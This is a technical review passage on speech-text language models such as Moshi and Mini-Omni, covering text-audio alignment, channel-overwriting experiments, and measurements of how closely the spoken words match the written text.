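In *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models*, Chou, Zhou and Livescu (2026) compared three kinds of model that started from the same small text model. The text-only model continues a transcript, the speech-only model continues a recording, and the speech-text model continues both. They trained each kind on three collections of 9,000 to 10,000 hours: Emilia (varied real recordings), MLS (audiobooks), and C4 (web text read aloud by a synthesizer).

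The speech-text model has no word-level alignment. Its text is two steps ahead of its speech, but because the text has no gaps, the lead in time can be much longer. A three-second prompt fills about 38 audio frames but contains only about 10 text tokens. To get the text two steps ahead of the audio, the model generates about 30 new text tokens, enough for more than eight seconds of speech, before it produces its first new spoken word.

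The researchers transcribed the generated speech and computed the transcript's perplexity with OLMo, a larger text model. They also used OLMo to compute the perplexity of the internal text, which needed no transcription. The table shows the results for prompts of the same type as the training data.

| Training data | Text-only model | Internal text of speech-text model | Transcribed speech of speech-text model | Speech-only model |
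|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emilia | 30.2 | 45.1 | 53.0 | 186.5 |
| MLS | 36.2 | 58.0 | 62.3 | 160.9 |
| C4 | 31.4 | 54.0 | 48.3 | 230.4 |

Adding text brings the speech much closer to the level of the text-only model. On Emilia prompts, the speech-text model has about the same perplexity as Llama-Mimi, a speech-only model with more than 16 times as many parameters and 24 times as much training audio. However, the speech-only models stay closer to the prompt's voice and score higher on audio quality.

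With Emilia and MLS, the transcribed speech is less predictable than the internal text, as expected if the voice or the recognizer garbles some words. With C4, the transcribed speech is more predictable. Chou and colleagues found the same reversal with each of four other text models, for all three types of prompt. C4 is web text, which contains many unusual names. If the voice or the recognizer replaces these with more common words, the transcript becomes more predictable than the text but less faithful to it.

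Perplexity is therefore a poor test of whether the text and audio agree in content. Suppose the text of a ten-token sentence has "fifteen" and the voice says "fifty". If the scoring model assigns "fifty" half the probability of "fifteen", the sentence's perplexity rises by only 7%, and if it assigns both the same probability, the perplexity doesn't change. The ratings of coherence and topic in the other experiments have the same limitation.

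Chou and colleagues also had to make the speech more likely to stop, because the voice could keep going after the text ended. Whenever the speech's end token was among the 150 most likely candidates, they added 15 to its score before sampling. This multiplies the token's odds by about 3.3 million, so even a one-in-a-million chance of stopping becomes about 77%. The rule as they describe it doesn't check whether the voice has finished the text, so it could also cut speech short. The perplexities were measured on speech with this correction, so they don't show that the two channels would end together without it.

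During training, the model learned to predict its internal text before its speech, as in SALM-Duplex. Chou and colleagues suggest that the model learns to write a text plan that then guides its speech. The order of learning fits that account, but it would be much the same if both channels drew on the same hidden states and speech took longer to learn.

### Does word-level padding harm language ability?

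Designers still disagree about how to align text with speech. *CharDuplex* (September 2026), a paper on voice models that play a character, aligns them only by turn. *HiPLEX* (October 2026) uses Moshi-style padded text, and the padding lets it train the choice of when to write a word separately from the choice of which word to write.

The argument against padding is that text models learned from unbroken sentences, and padding breaks sentences up. *TurnGuide* adds that word-level text gives the voice information about a word only when it is already saying that word, and that it relies on timestamps that are often slightly wrong. FLM-Audio's lower HellaSwag score with word-level text supports the first point, and the better results with grouped text are consistent with all three points.

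Yao and colleagues also cite the Moshi paper as reporting the damage. Moshi did lose some knowledge of text, scoring 49.7% on MMLU, a written multiple-choice exam, compared with 54.3% for Helium. But Défossez and colleagues attribute the loss to training on audio, which leaves fewer of the network's parameters for text. Chou and colleagues' results support this explanation. Their model's internal text has no padding between words but is still much less predictable than the text-only model's output, at 45.1 against 30.2 on Emilia. Learning to speak seems to reduce a model's language ability somewhat, however its text is arranged.

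The base model also affects the results. GLM-4-Voice had already learned to write text in unbroken blocks, much like the grouped scheme, while the Moshi-style version had to learn padding from 2,000 hours of phone calls. Moshi itself learned padding from millions of hours of audio, and half of its pre-training batches were ordinary text. Without those text batches, its TriviaQA accuracy drops from 22.8% to 18.3%. Copying Moshi's alignment without the text batches is therefore not a fair test of its method.

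Padding probably does some harm when training is short or the base model was trained on unbroken text. The evidence that this harm is unavoidable is weak, and F-Actor's word-level version stayed on topic best once the text led the audio by 160 milliseconds.

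## Experiments that overwrite the text channel

Experimenters can test whether the text causes the speech by replacing a running model's predicted tokens on one channel with tokens they choose, a technique called teacher forcing, and observing the other channel. This test is more direct than training experiments, which compare whole models. If the speech matches whatever text the experimenter supplies, the text controls the speech under those conditions. The most important condition is the delay between the channels.

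### Starting and silencing Moshi

The simplest intervention forces a single token. While the user talks, Moshi's text channel contains PAD. Défossez and colleagues found that forcing an EPAD, the token that announces a word, makes Moshi start talking immediately. When they tested Moshi on spoken questions, they added an EPAD after each question to trigger the answer. Conversely, Shih, Raj and colleagues (2025) report in *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* that forcing a PAD keeps Moshi silent.

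The text channel can therefore control when Moshi speaks. Because an EPAD does not specify a word, forcing it does not test whether the text also determines which words Moshi speaks.

Moshi sometimes starts talking unprompted. Nishi (2026), in *Causal Analysis and Mitigation of Spurious Onsets in Full-Duplex Speech LLMs*, tested Moshi and PersonaPlex, a fine-tuned version of Moshi with adjustable voice and role. Each model answered one request and then received five minutes of digital silence. In 40 runs each, Moshi spoke again in 30% and PersonaPlex in 27.5%. Nishi summed the probabilities of all word tokens on the text channel in every frame. At each of the 23 onsets, the sum was below 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ one frame earlier and at least 0.96 in the onset frame. The network's prediction therefore changes from near-certain silence to near-certain speech within 80 milliseconds, which rules out the chance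 sampling of improbable tokens as the cause of these onsets.

This complicates the interpretation of the forced EPAD. A text token is enough to start the voice, but in normal operation, before the model samples the token, the hidden state has almost completely determined whether the voice will start.

Nishi's remedy also acts on the text channel. When the model is about to write a first word, a program compares its next-token predictions for the same text history with the user's latest speech included and with that speech muted. If the predictions are nearly the same, the onset is not a reply to the user, and the program suppresses the word. The published confidence bounds imply that, at the middle threshold, the program suppressed all 225 spurious onsets in Moshi's test runs and all 95 in PersonaPlex's, along with one genuine reply in 800. But Nishi defines an onset as a word token on the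 text channel, so these counts apply to the audio only if the voice is silent whenever the text channel is. Running a speech detector on the output audio would check that.

### The sign of the delay

Offsetting the text and audio channels in time helps to test words as well as onsets, because the leading channel determines the content. If the text is two seconds ahead, each word enters the model 25 frames before its sound is due, and the audio tokens determine only its pronunciation. If the audio is two seconds ahead, the sound of each word is fixed 25 frames before its text is due, and the text can only transcribe it.

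Défossez and colleagues turned this into two tools by supplying the leading channel from outside and ignoring the model's own predictions for it:

| | Text 2 s ahead | Audio 2 s ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter supplies | text | audio |
| Model generates | audio | text |
| The model works as a | speech synthesizer | speech recognizer |
| WER on LibriSpeech (2024) | 4.7% | 5.7% |

Neither tool was state of the art in 2024. The synthesizer NaturalSpeech 3 had a word error rate of 1.8%, though it needs the whole text in advance. A streaming recognizer with a similar delay had a word error rate of 3.6%.

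The 4.7% figure is the most informative one about causation. The sentences came from a test set, so hidden states that produced both text and speech cannot explain the match. The model spoke those words because the experimenter had put them in the text channel. The separate recognizer that transcribed the speech probably made some of the errors. The test covered only read sentences of 4 to 10 seconds.

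The recognizer is equally good evidence that audio can influence text. When the delay is reversed so that text lags behind audio, the same kind of network transcribes the audio.

### Supplying the words but not their timing

A sentence from a test set has no padding, and the model expects padding between words. Kyutai's procedure leaves its placement to the model:

1. At the end of each word, the model draws its next text token as usual.
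2. If the draw is PAD or EPAD, the program keeps it and repeats step 1.
3. If the draw is anything else, the program discards it and writes the next supplied word, one token per frame. Then it returns to step 1.

In the invented example below, the supplied words are "nine fifteen", and "fifteen" consists of two tokens.

| Frame | Model draws | Program writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | EPAD | EPAD |
| 2 | "ten" | "nine" |
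| 3 | PAD | PAD |
| 4 | EPAD | EPAD |
| 5 | "thirty" | "fif" |
| 6 | (ignored) | "teen" |
| 7 | PAD | PAD |

The program uses the draws "ten" and "thirty" only as signals that a word is due, so the experimenter controls the content while the model controls the timing. A word's approximate time in the audio is the time of the frame where the program inserted it plus the two-second delay.

If the model samples too few padding tokens, the speech becomes too fast. The program tracks the recent share of padding tokens and adds a small bonus to their scores when that share falls below a target. A bonus of 0.5, for example, multiplies their odds by 1.65, raising a probability of 50% to 62%.

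Kyutai used the synthesizer to produce more than 20,000 hours of dialogue for Moshi's last training stage. Any word it misread could have become a training example in which the text and voice didn't match.

### Delayed streams modeling

*Streaming Sequence-to-Sequence Learning with Delayed Streams Modeling* (Zeghidour, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this approach. Developers align two or more streams before training, shift them by chosen delays and train one model on the result. The model needs no separate rule for when to read more input and when to write output. In principle, the method could also handle streams other than text and audio.

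The voice can start before the text is complete, as long as the text stays ahead. Kyutai's later synthesizer accepts words while a language model is still generating them, and produces its first audio 220 milliseconds after the first text token. In Kyutai's speech recognition, the delay is a number of frames rather than a fixed amount of clock time, so the server can shorten it by processing frames faster. When the user stops speaking, the server processes the remaining half second at about four times normal speed, which cuts the wait to about 125 milliseconds.

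A 2026 successor, *Factorized Delayed Streams Modeling for LLM-based Streaming ASR*, splits the choice of text token in two. The model first computes a probability b of waiting. Only if it does not wait does it choose a word token v from the ordinary vocabulary of its language model:

P(wait) = b

P(v) = (1 − b) · P(v | not waiting)

At a delay of 480 milliseconds, this lowered the average word error rate on LibriSpeech from 6.5% to 6.2% and the character error rate on Japanese speech from 7.3% to 6.5%. The system only transcribes, but in a model that talks, the same split would let an experimenter change b to move a word in time, or change the word without changing its timing. Kyutai's procedure gets a similar separation by inspecting each draw.

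The nominal delay can be far from the real one. *Look Less, Hear Better* reports the real delays for Voxtral Realtime, which uses the same method. At a nominal delay of 80 milliseconds, the median word appears 0.77 seconds after its sound ends. At 240, 480 and 960 milliseconds, the medians are 0.93, 1.17 and 1.65 seconds. The excess is 0.69 seconds every time, which looks more like a fixed offset than extra delay on difficult words. A single shift would correct the median, but the offset has to be measured first. At the 480-millisecond setting, further training that rewarded early output cut the median from 1.17 to 1.04 seconds and made the transcripts more accurate.

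### What follows at zero delay

Moshi runs with no delay between text and audio in conversation, so the experiments with a two-second delay don't establish how its text and voice interact there. Within each step, the Depth Transformer reads both the new text token and the context vector z(s), so either could determine the sound.

If an experimenter changes "Paris" to "Rome" just as Moshi is about to say "Paris", the text token favours "Rome" while the Temporal Transformer's output vector still favours "Paris". Such conflicts are rare in training data where text and speech match, so it is hard to predict whether the voice will say "Rome", say "Paris", or start one word and finish the other. A change from "fifteen" to "fifty" should be easier for the voice to follow, because the words start with much the same sound, and by the time they differ, the Temporal Transformer has read the new token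 as part of its input.

Influence can also run from the voice to the text, and Moshi's pre-training, with its varying delays, gave the network practice in both directions.

Nishi's method of running two continuations from the same saved state would suit this question well. The experimenter would change one word in one copy, let both continue and transcribe the audio. Ordinary sampling also allows a version without overwriting. Once z(s) is fixed, the text token is a random draw, and that draw can affect the audio only through the token it selects. Suppose z(s) gives "nine" a probability of 80% and "ten" 20%, and a developer repeats the step a thousand times with different random numbers. The token caused the word if the voice says "ten" in exactly the runs where the text has "ten", and had no effect if the voice says "ten" equally often with either token. The forced EPAD is a test of this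 kind for the start of speech. For individual words at zero delay, the two-second results make an effect of the text plausible but don't show how large it is.

### Mini-Omni's borrowed text

Mini-Omni can overwrite its text at every step as part of normal operation. Xie and Wu found that the model reasoned less well when speaking, and that its spoken answers tended to be simpler than its written ones. They therefore use batch-parallel decoding, which runs two copies of the model on the same question. One copy writes text only. The other produces text and audio, but the program replaces its text tokens with the first copy's tokens at the same positions, so the second copy speaks the first copy's answer.

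The method makes sense only if the speaking copy's own text is worse than the text that replaces it. So producing audio must affect what the model writes, even though text and audio come from separate output heads. If a developer logged the discarded text by mistake, the log would contain an answer the user never heard, possibly a simpler or less accurate one.

Mini-Omni's long text lead helps here because the borrowed words reach the speaking copy well before most of their sounds are due, much as in Kyutai's synthesizer. Xie and Wu say that the method transfers the model's text abilities to speech "almost entirely", which would be impossible if the voice ignored the borrowed text. But this claim is about the quality of the answers, and a voice could skip or mispronounce words without spoiling many answers.

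The text controls the voice but gets no feedback from it, because the text-only copy never receives the audio tokens. If the voice drops a word, the text continues as though that word had been spoken. The Thinker and Talker in the Qwen-Omni models also have this one-way control, but they are different networks.

### Inserting facts during a conversation

Some systems bring in outside text to correct the model's information without dictating its words. *MoshiRAG* (Chien, Orsini and colleagues, 2026) adds a text token to Moshi that calls for a search.

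While a language model or a web search looks for the answer, Moshi keeps talking, typically giving a rough reply or saying something like "Let me check that for you". Chien and colleagues aim to get the result back within two seconds, because speech models often take more than three seconds to reach the key word of an answer.

An encoder turns the result into vectors, and the system adds one vector to the Temporal Transformer's input at each step, so the result never appears on the text channel. A reference of 250 tokens would take 20 seconds to feed in this way, so a compression network first shortens it to a quarter of its length, which takes five seconds. Moshi's text remains a record of its speech. But the added vectors change the hidden state that produces both the text and the voice, so a correct spoken answer cannot show that the written words caused it.

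*Context Spanning* (Go, Kim and colleagues, 2026) writes the result on the text channel between a start marker and an end marker, one token per frame. It fills the model's audio slots with silence and the user's with a steady tone. The model processes the whole insertion in one pass, without sampling any tokens. The insertion and the next normal step together take 62 milliseconds for 256 inserted frames, which fits within one 80-millisecond frame, but 86 milliseconds for 600, which does not.

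These insertions break the link between frame numbers and time. A text of 250 tokens occupies as many positions as 20 seconds of conversation, but the user notices no pause. Anyone who calculates word times by counting frames has to exclude the inserted tokens. Go and colleagues also write all numbers as words, because Moshi splits numbers into digits, which often misaligned the frames.

They report how often the reference contained the correct answer and how often the model then answered correctly. With GPT-4.1 as the source of the references, the results were:

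| Question set | MoshiRAG: reference correct | MoshiRAG: answer correct | Context Spanning: reference correct | Context Spanning: answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Questions | 87.8% | 80.6% | 89.9% | 83.3% |
| Web Questions | 77.7% | 68.9% | 79.4% | 66.7% |
| TriviaQA | 86.8% | 78.2% | 91.1% | 83.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 70.8% | 43.2% | 75.7% | 67.4% |

Subtracting the second figure from the first gives the minimum share of questions on which the model had the right reference and still answered wrongly. On GSM8K this is 27.6% for MoshiRAG and 8.3% for Context Spanning. The true shares may be higher, since some correct answers may not depend on the reference. This is a serious concern for Llama Questions, where the original Moshi scores 62.3% without a reference. It scores only 2.1% on GSM8K, so nearly all the correct answers there must depend on the inserted text.

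Go and colleagues attribute MoshiRAG's loss of exact values to its compression, and the large gap in mathematics fits that explanation. But their model also started from PersonaPlex and was trained on different synthetic dialogues, and on Web Questions it made less use of correct references than MoshiRAG did. The more general finding is that a model can learn to use the text between the markers to influence its voice seconds later, without reading that text aloud.

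### Reasoning and transcripts on the same channel

Shih, Raj and colleagues fine-tuned Moshi to use its text channel for a transcript of the user's question, then for its own reasoning, and then for the text of its spoken answer. The transcript runs six frames, or 480 milliseconds, behind the user. Moshi speaks only the answer, and its audio channel is silent during the rest.

Special tokens mark the start and end of the reasoning. In a faster version, the model begins to reason before the user finishes speaking, and the reasoning tokens go into the gaps between the transcribed words. Two more tokens mark the switches, one to reasoning and one back to the transcript. A log of this channel can alternate between the user's words and the model's reasoning several times before reaching a word that Moshi says.

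The extra text raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 30.2% to 77.7%. Without the user transcript, accuracy rose only to 55.8%. In a separate test on GSM8K, accuracy was 17.5% after fine-tuning with written reasoning and 3.5% after fine-tuning on the same questions and answers without it. Shih and colleagues also overwrite the channel while the model runs, forcing the token that opens the reasoning if the model has not started to reason when the user's question ends.

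In *Chronological Thinking in Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Language Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model fills the time in which the user talks with short notes, such as what the user wants and which facts apply, instead of silence tokens. The notes sit between an opening and a closing marker, and a third marker shows where the spoken answer begins. Four seconds of user speech gives 50 frames, with one text token per frame. The opening and closing markers take two of these tokens, so the training data keeps as many complete notes as fit into the other 48. The part of the network that produces speech receives the notes along with the rest of the text, and has to learn from examples not to say them.

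*RetroThinker* (Shih, Peng et al., 2026) trains Moshi to mark each step of its reasoning as right or wrong and correct the wrong ones. The model cannot delete text it has already streamed, so mistakes stay in the text channel. In one published example, the model writes that a rug is 5 feet wide, marks this as wrong, and then works out that the width is 8 feet. Someone who searches the log for false statements will find the 5-foot width, which the user never heard. The team measured accuracy on a transcript of the audio rather than on the text channel, because the audio is what reaches the user.

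Tools that compare text with speech must therefore keep track of the markers. Suppose the channel contains 40 words of reasoning and a 12-word answer, and the voice reads the answer perfectly. A program that uses the whole channel as its reference counts 40 missing words out of 52, a word error rate of 77%. Removing the reasoning from the reference reduces the rate to zero. If a logging program strips out special tokens, as many do to make text readable, the reader can't tell which words were meant for the listener without checking the audio. DuplexSLA avoids much of this problem by putting plans and tool calls in a separate channel.

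### From supplied text to free conversation

If a model's speech follows supplied text, the model can read aloud, but its speech may still depart from text it generates itself, even at the same delay. Supplied text is correct, fluent and complete, whereas in conversation the model samples each word, continues from its own earlier mistakes and may have to stop when the user interrupts. Kyutai's synthesizer could also look ahead two seconds in the text, which Moshi cannot do.

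Overwriting could also overstate how often text and speech differ. Test sentences contain names and phrasings that the model would rarely choose, and it may speak them less accurately than its own words. In conversation, shared hidden states could also make the text and speech agree more often than the 4.7% suggests. Overwriting therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often freely generated text and speech differ. Measuring that requires letting the model generate both freely.

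## Measurements of whether the spoken words match the written ones

In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had four models hold simulated conversations. When Moshi generated both channels freely, its text and speech differed by about two words in a hundred. Other models did much worse, mostly in long answers and long conversations.

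### The test and its background noise

Evaluators usually transcribe the generated speech and compute the transcript's word error rate (WER) against the model's own text channel. Before comparing the two texts, they normalize both the same way, typically by lowercasing them and removing punctuation. They may also spell out numbers, so that "9:15" and "nine fifteen" count as the same.

Suppose a model writes a 100-word answer and its voice reads the first 60 words correctly, then stops. The 40 missing words count as deletions, so the word error rate (WER) is 40%. The WER is also 40% if the voice reads the whole answer but gets 40 words wrong, so an evaluator needs separate counts of substitutions, deletions and insertions as well as the total. The WER can also exceed 100%. If the voice reads a ten-word answer three times, the 20 extra words count as insertions and the WER is 200%.

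Some errors appear even when an ordinary synthesizer reads a script. *Beyond Dyadic Memory* (2026) describes a benchmark with 9,599 synthesized pieces of dialogue. Whisper's transcripts differed from the scripts by 2.14% because of mistakes by the synthesizer, the recognizer or both. Moshi's rate in the first eight minutes of conversation was 1.7 to 2.5%, so it may include hardly any real disagreement between its text and its speech.

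WER is much noisier for a single recording than for an average over many. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM Is All You Need*, discarded training examples with a WER above 15%, which they say is close to the 95th percentile for clean synthetic speech. About one clean recording in twenty would therefore have a WER at least that high. An average WER of 15% over hundreds of answers is strong evidence that the speech doesn't match the text, but the same WER for one answer is very weak evidence.

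### Long answers

*VocalBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 200 spoken English requests, mostly for advice or instructions. Many models wrote a long answer but cut the speech short or left sentences out of it. SLAM-Omni, LLaMA-Omni, Qwen2.5-Omni and two sizes of VocalNet were the exceptions, with word error rates between 1.2% and 6.1%. The other seven models had rates between 11.5% and 38.0%, including 19.6% for Mini-Omni and 36.3% for its successor, Mini-Omni2.

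*TELEVAL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a similar test on a benchmark of mostly Chinese, mostly factual questions. It measures consistency, defined as 1 − WER for English and 1 − CER for Chinese. Six models appear in both studies, and the table shows consistency converted back into an error rate.

| Model | WER, Liu and colleagues | Error rate, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
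| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Freeze-Omni | 11.5% | 1.9% |
| GLM-4-Voice | 11.6% | 5.6% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 18.7% | 4.3% |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 23.5% | 8.7% |
| Kimi-Audio | 38.0% | 3.3% |

Five of the six models have less than half the error rate on the mostly factual questions, and Kimi-Audio has less than a tenth. The language and the unit of counting also differ, so the table does not isolate the effect of length. Truncation is still the most likely explanation, because short answers have little to cut off. Agreement depends heavily on what people ask, and a figure from short factual questions can greatly overstate it for a product that gives long explanations.

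Among the other models in the Chinese study, Qwen3-Omni reached a consistency of 97.9%, GPT-4o-Audio 98.1% and LLaMA-Omni2 98.2%. Xiaomi's MiMo-Audio-Instruct reached 31.6%. It also had the lowest automatic audio-quality score, at 1.80, while the other models scored between 2.45 and 3.49. Its audio may have contained different words, or the right words may have been too indistinct for the recognizer. Li and colleagues warn that transcription errors can contribute to low scores.

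### Short answers and one long number

Mini-Omni's WER is much lower when its answers are short. Gong asked Mini-Omni, Mini-Omni2 and MiniMind-O the same 20 English questions and told them to answer in one short sentence. Mini-Omni's WER was 1.9%, about a tenth of its rate on the requests for advice, and Mini-Omni2's was 4.3%. The table gives character error rates by length of answer, with the number of answers in parentheses.

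| Length of answer | Mini-Omni | Mini-Omni2 | MiniMind-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 words | 2.0% (8) | 5.0% (14) | 5.3% (8) |
| 16–30 words | 0.4% (12) | 0.6% (6) | 13.3% (11) |
| 31–60 words | – | – | 4.3% (1) |
| All answers | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.6% |

Nearly all of MiniMind-O's 13.3% average CER on medium-length answers comes from one question, about the speed of light, which has a CER of 141%. Without that question, the average is 0.5%, about the same as those of the other two models. The per-question results therefore don't support Gong's conclusion that MiniMind-O falls behind on medium-length answers, where the voice must stay accurate through a whole clause.

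The text of that answer contained "299,792,458", and Gong suspects that the recognizer wrote the number out in words. This probably explains only part of the score. The question's WER of 147.1% means 25 errors in 17 words, the only combination that gives this rate for an answer of 16 to 30 words. Spelling out the number takes 14 words, which causes about 14 errors. The other 11 may come from a second number in the answer or from actual errors in the speech.

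The answer about who invented the telephone has a CER of 42.5%, apparently because of the spelling of a name. These two answers account for 95% of MiniMind-O's total error, and the other 18 have an average CER of 0.5%.

In a separate consistency test, MiniMind-O's speech also showed no sign of losing alignment with the text as the text got longer. The standard version had a CER of 15.3% on short answers, 8.7% on medium ones and 6.8% on long ones. The width of the speech module had a clearer effect. Reducing it from 768 to 512 raised the average CER from 9.0% to 17.5%, and reducing it to 384 raised the CER to 27.7%. All three versions used the same order of text and audio tokens, so a network that is too small can make the spoken and written words disagree even when the delay scheme is unchanged.

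### Long conversations

The October 2026 study by Kim and colleagues covers newer full-duplex models and follows them over time. A language model with a synthetic voice played the user in 90 conversations with each model, and each conversation was meant to last ten minutes. The table gives the WER between the text channel and the transcribed speech.

| Minute | Moshi | MiniCPM-o 4.5 | PersonaPlex | Raon-SpeechChat |
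|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 2.4% | 5.8% | 10.1% |
| 5th | 1.8% | 10.1% | 9.4% | 10.3% |
| 8th | 1.8% | 11.0% | 24.3% | 16.4% |
| 9th | 6.4% | 12.3% | 32.8% | 53.6% |
| 10th | – | 15.5% | 97.9% | 98.7% |

The models fail in different ways. PersonaPlex's articulation breaks down, so the recognizer can make out little of what it says. Raon-SpeechChat sometimes says something different from its text. In one example, the text is "I'll confirm with Sarah", but the transcript of the speech is "Al can use Sparta the base expense. Sarah". MiniCPM-o 4.5's text gets further and further ahead of its speech, although its training data gives each second only the words that start in that second. In a long conversation, a model can evidently drift away from a timing rule it learned from examples.

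Moshi's 6.4% WER in the ninth minute comes from only 17 of the 90 conversations, because by then it had stopped responding in most of them. In the tenth minute there was too little speech to measure. A low WER also doesn't mean that the answer was good. In one conversation Moshi said "I've got a few things" eight times in a row, which would count as a perfect match if its text also repeated the phrase.

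PersonaPlex is a fine-tuned Moshi with the same padding and frames, yet its WER in the eighth minute was more than ten times Moshi's, so the padding scheme alone can't explain the collapse. Kim and colleagues reduced the collapse without changing the token layout by training PersonaPlex to imitate its own behaviour in short conversations and compressing the older parts of the history. Its WER in the tenth minute fell from 97.9% to 11.2%, and was 10.9% in the twentieth. The long history therefore seems to be the main cause of the collapse.

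The scoring for MiniCPM-o 4.5 hides some disagreement between text and speech. The model's text runs ahead of its audio, so when a user interrupts, a long unspoken ending would count as deletions. Kim and colleagues therefore find the beginning of the text that best matches the transcript and drop the rest if it is at least five words long and at least 10% of the text. In the example of the voice that stops after 60 of 100 words, this rule would remove the last 40 words and lower the WER from 40% to zero. They acknowledge that the rule may mask real deletions. The model's true rate in the tenth minute may therefore be higher than 15.5%.

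### Errors that a delay or padding scheme can cause

| Error | Effect on the count | Possible link to timing |
|---|---|---|
| Speech stops early | Deletions at the end | Text can finish long before the voice |
| Skipped or repeated words | Deletions or insertions in the middle | The voice loses its place in text that is far ahead |
| Wrong words | Substitutions | The voice must start a word before it has enough of the text |
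| Numerals and names | Substitutions and insertions | A digit can arrive after the voice needs it |
| Recognizer mistakes | All three | None |

Truncation is mainly a risk for models whose text runs ahead of the audio. In correctly aligned Moshi-style data, text and voice are never much more than a word apart, so stopping both at once loses very little. In Mini-Omni, an end-of-audio token that comes too early can leave most of a written answer unspoken. But Qwen2.5-Omni's text also runs ahead, and its WER was 1.2%, so a long text lead does not by itself make truncation likely.

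The Qwen Team gave a similar explanation for skipped words in its earlier models, attributing them to mismatched token rates. No published count separates skips from truncation for the models that Liu and colleagues tested, so the share of those models' errors caused by losing position in the text is unknown.

Chen and colleagues directly tested how the timing of the text affects wrong words in the speech. Their system, built in November 2026, has one network that writes text and another that speaks it. The speaking network is a smaller version of Moshi's design and receives only the text tokens, not the hidden states behind them. They trained four versions of the speaking network, with the text 0, 2, 4 or 6 frames ahead of the audio, and tested them on 150 dialogues.

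Without a lead, the WER was 19.9 percentage points higher than with a four-frame lead, and almost four times as high, which puts the two rates at roughly 27% and 7%. Substitutions made up about two thirds of the difference and insertions most of the rest. Deletions hardly changed, so the voice still skipped few words but often said the wrong ones. A lead of two frames (160 milliseconds) removed most of the extra errors, and six frames were no better than four.

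Moshi has no text lead in conversation either, yet its WER is about 2%, probably because its voice also receives the hidden state, which can already contain the coming word. The two networks differ in size and training, so the comparison is only suggestive. If this explanation is right, Moshi's spoken words match its text partly because of information that reaches the voice without passing through the text channel.

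Numbers can lower the measured match between text and speech for several reasons. A digit can reach Moshi's voice too late, which is a timing problem. A recognizer can also write "1984" as words, which counts as an error even though the speech is correct. Some text has no natural spoken form. Liu and colleagues found that Kimi-Audio and some other models answer mathematical questions with complex formulas, which lowers their scores when only the speech is evaluated.

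*PromptTTSD* (2026), which describes a synthesizer for expressive dialogue, also reports that recognizers often transcribe laughter and other vocal sounds incorrectly, which raises the CER of every system in its comparison. One of those systems, Eleven-v3, occasionally read parts of its style instructions aloud. Those insertions are real mismatches between the intended text and the speech, but they are not timing errors.

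The way a model splits its text can create errors that no listener would notice. If "hello" arrives in two chunks as "hel lo", a simple comparison counts one substitution and one deletion. Kim and colleagues remove the spaces in such cases and accept the match if the letters are identical. The transcripts of Chen and colleagues have the opposite problem. They join consecutive utterances without a space, which inflates the WER of every version.

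### A detector that needs no transcript

Kyutai came across a different kind of check when it compressed Moshi by storing its weights with fewer bits. Damaged versions of the model produced odd patterns in the tokens themselves, and Kyutai measured these with entropy:

H = −Σ p(v) · log p(v)

where p(v) is the share of token v in a stretch of 64 frames, or about five seconds. A text channel that contains nothing but PAD has an entropy of exactly zero, and more varied tokens give a higher value. Kyutai calculated the entropy for the text and for each audio stream, then labelled every window of 64 frames:

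| Label | Text channel | Audio tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Normal silence | Entropy is 0 | Median entropy is at most 2 |
| Background noise | Entropy is 0 | Median entropy is above 2 |
| Repetitive text | Entropy is above 0 but nearly constant (slope below 0.001) | – |
| Gibberish | Entropy is above 3.5 | – |
| Noisy speech | Neither of the first two labels applies | Entropy differs between streams by a standard deviation above 0.6 |

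The "background noise" label is the one that bears on agreement, because it marks a silent text channel with active audio. Kyutai generated 500 samples with each version of the model and divided each sample into 16 windows. The uncompressed Moshi had no artifact in 95.8% of the windows, and at most 0.1% had silent text with active audio. Storing the weights with 4 bits barely changed the share of clean windows, which was 95.7% or 94.0%, depending on how many weights shared one scaling factor (32 or 256). Stronger compression had a much larger effect:

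| Weights | No artifact | Gibberish | Noisy speech | Silent text, active audio | Repetitive text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits, blocks of 32 | 80.7% | 0.5% | 4.7% | 5.9% | 8.1% |
| 3 bits, blocks of 256 | 62.7% | 0.2% | 12.2% | 3.1% | 21.9% |
| 2 bits, blocks of 32 | 45.4% | 12.7% | 40.9% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Each window apparently gets only one label, and at 2 bits most of the faulty windows are labeled as noisy speech or gibberish. The lower figure of 0.5% therefore doesn't mean that text and audio agree better.

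The detector takes little compute, since it needs only the tokens that the model has already produced, and it avoids the recognizer's mistakes. But it misses most of what WER measures. Saying "fifty" for "fifteen" hardly affects the entropy of either channel. The detector would also usually miss a few words added by the voice after its text has ended. The text entropy must be zero throughout a 64-frame window, and each value also depends on the 64 frames before it, so one written word anywhere in about ten seconds rules out the label. Active audio may also be noise with no words in it.

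Kyutai has no label for the reverse case, in which the text continues while the voice is silent. The same measurements could define one as text entropy above zero with audio entropy of at most 2. Other models would need different thresholds, and the method would not work for some designs. Mini-Omni's text channel, for example, contains only padding for most of a long answer while the voice speaks normally, and the detector would label all of that a fault.

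### When each word is spoken

*SpokenUS* (2026), which describes a simulated user for testing dialogue systems, measures "text-speech alignment" by WER, which covers only the wording. Kim and colleagues even allow for timing differences in their score by pairing each stretch of speech with any text from one second before it starts to one second after it ends. This is sensible for comparing words, but it removes most of the information about timing.

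In the invented example below, two models produce identical recordings of the sentence "The train leaves at nine fifteen." Model A writes each word in the 80-millisecond frame where its sound starts. Model B writes one word per frame without pausing. The last two columns show the delay between each word's text and its sound.

| Word | Sound starts (s) | Model A's text (s) | Model B's text (s) | Offset, A (s) | Offset, B (s) |
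|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| train | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| leaves | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| at | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| nine | 1.35 | 1.28 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
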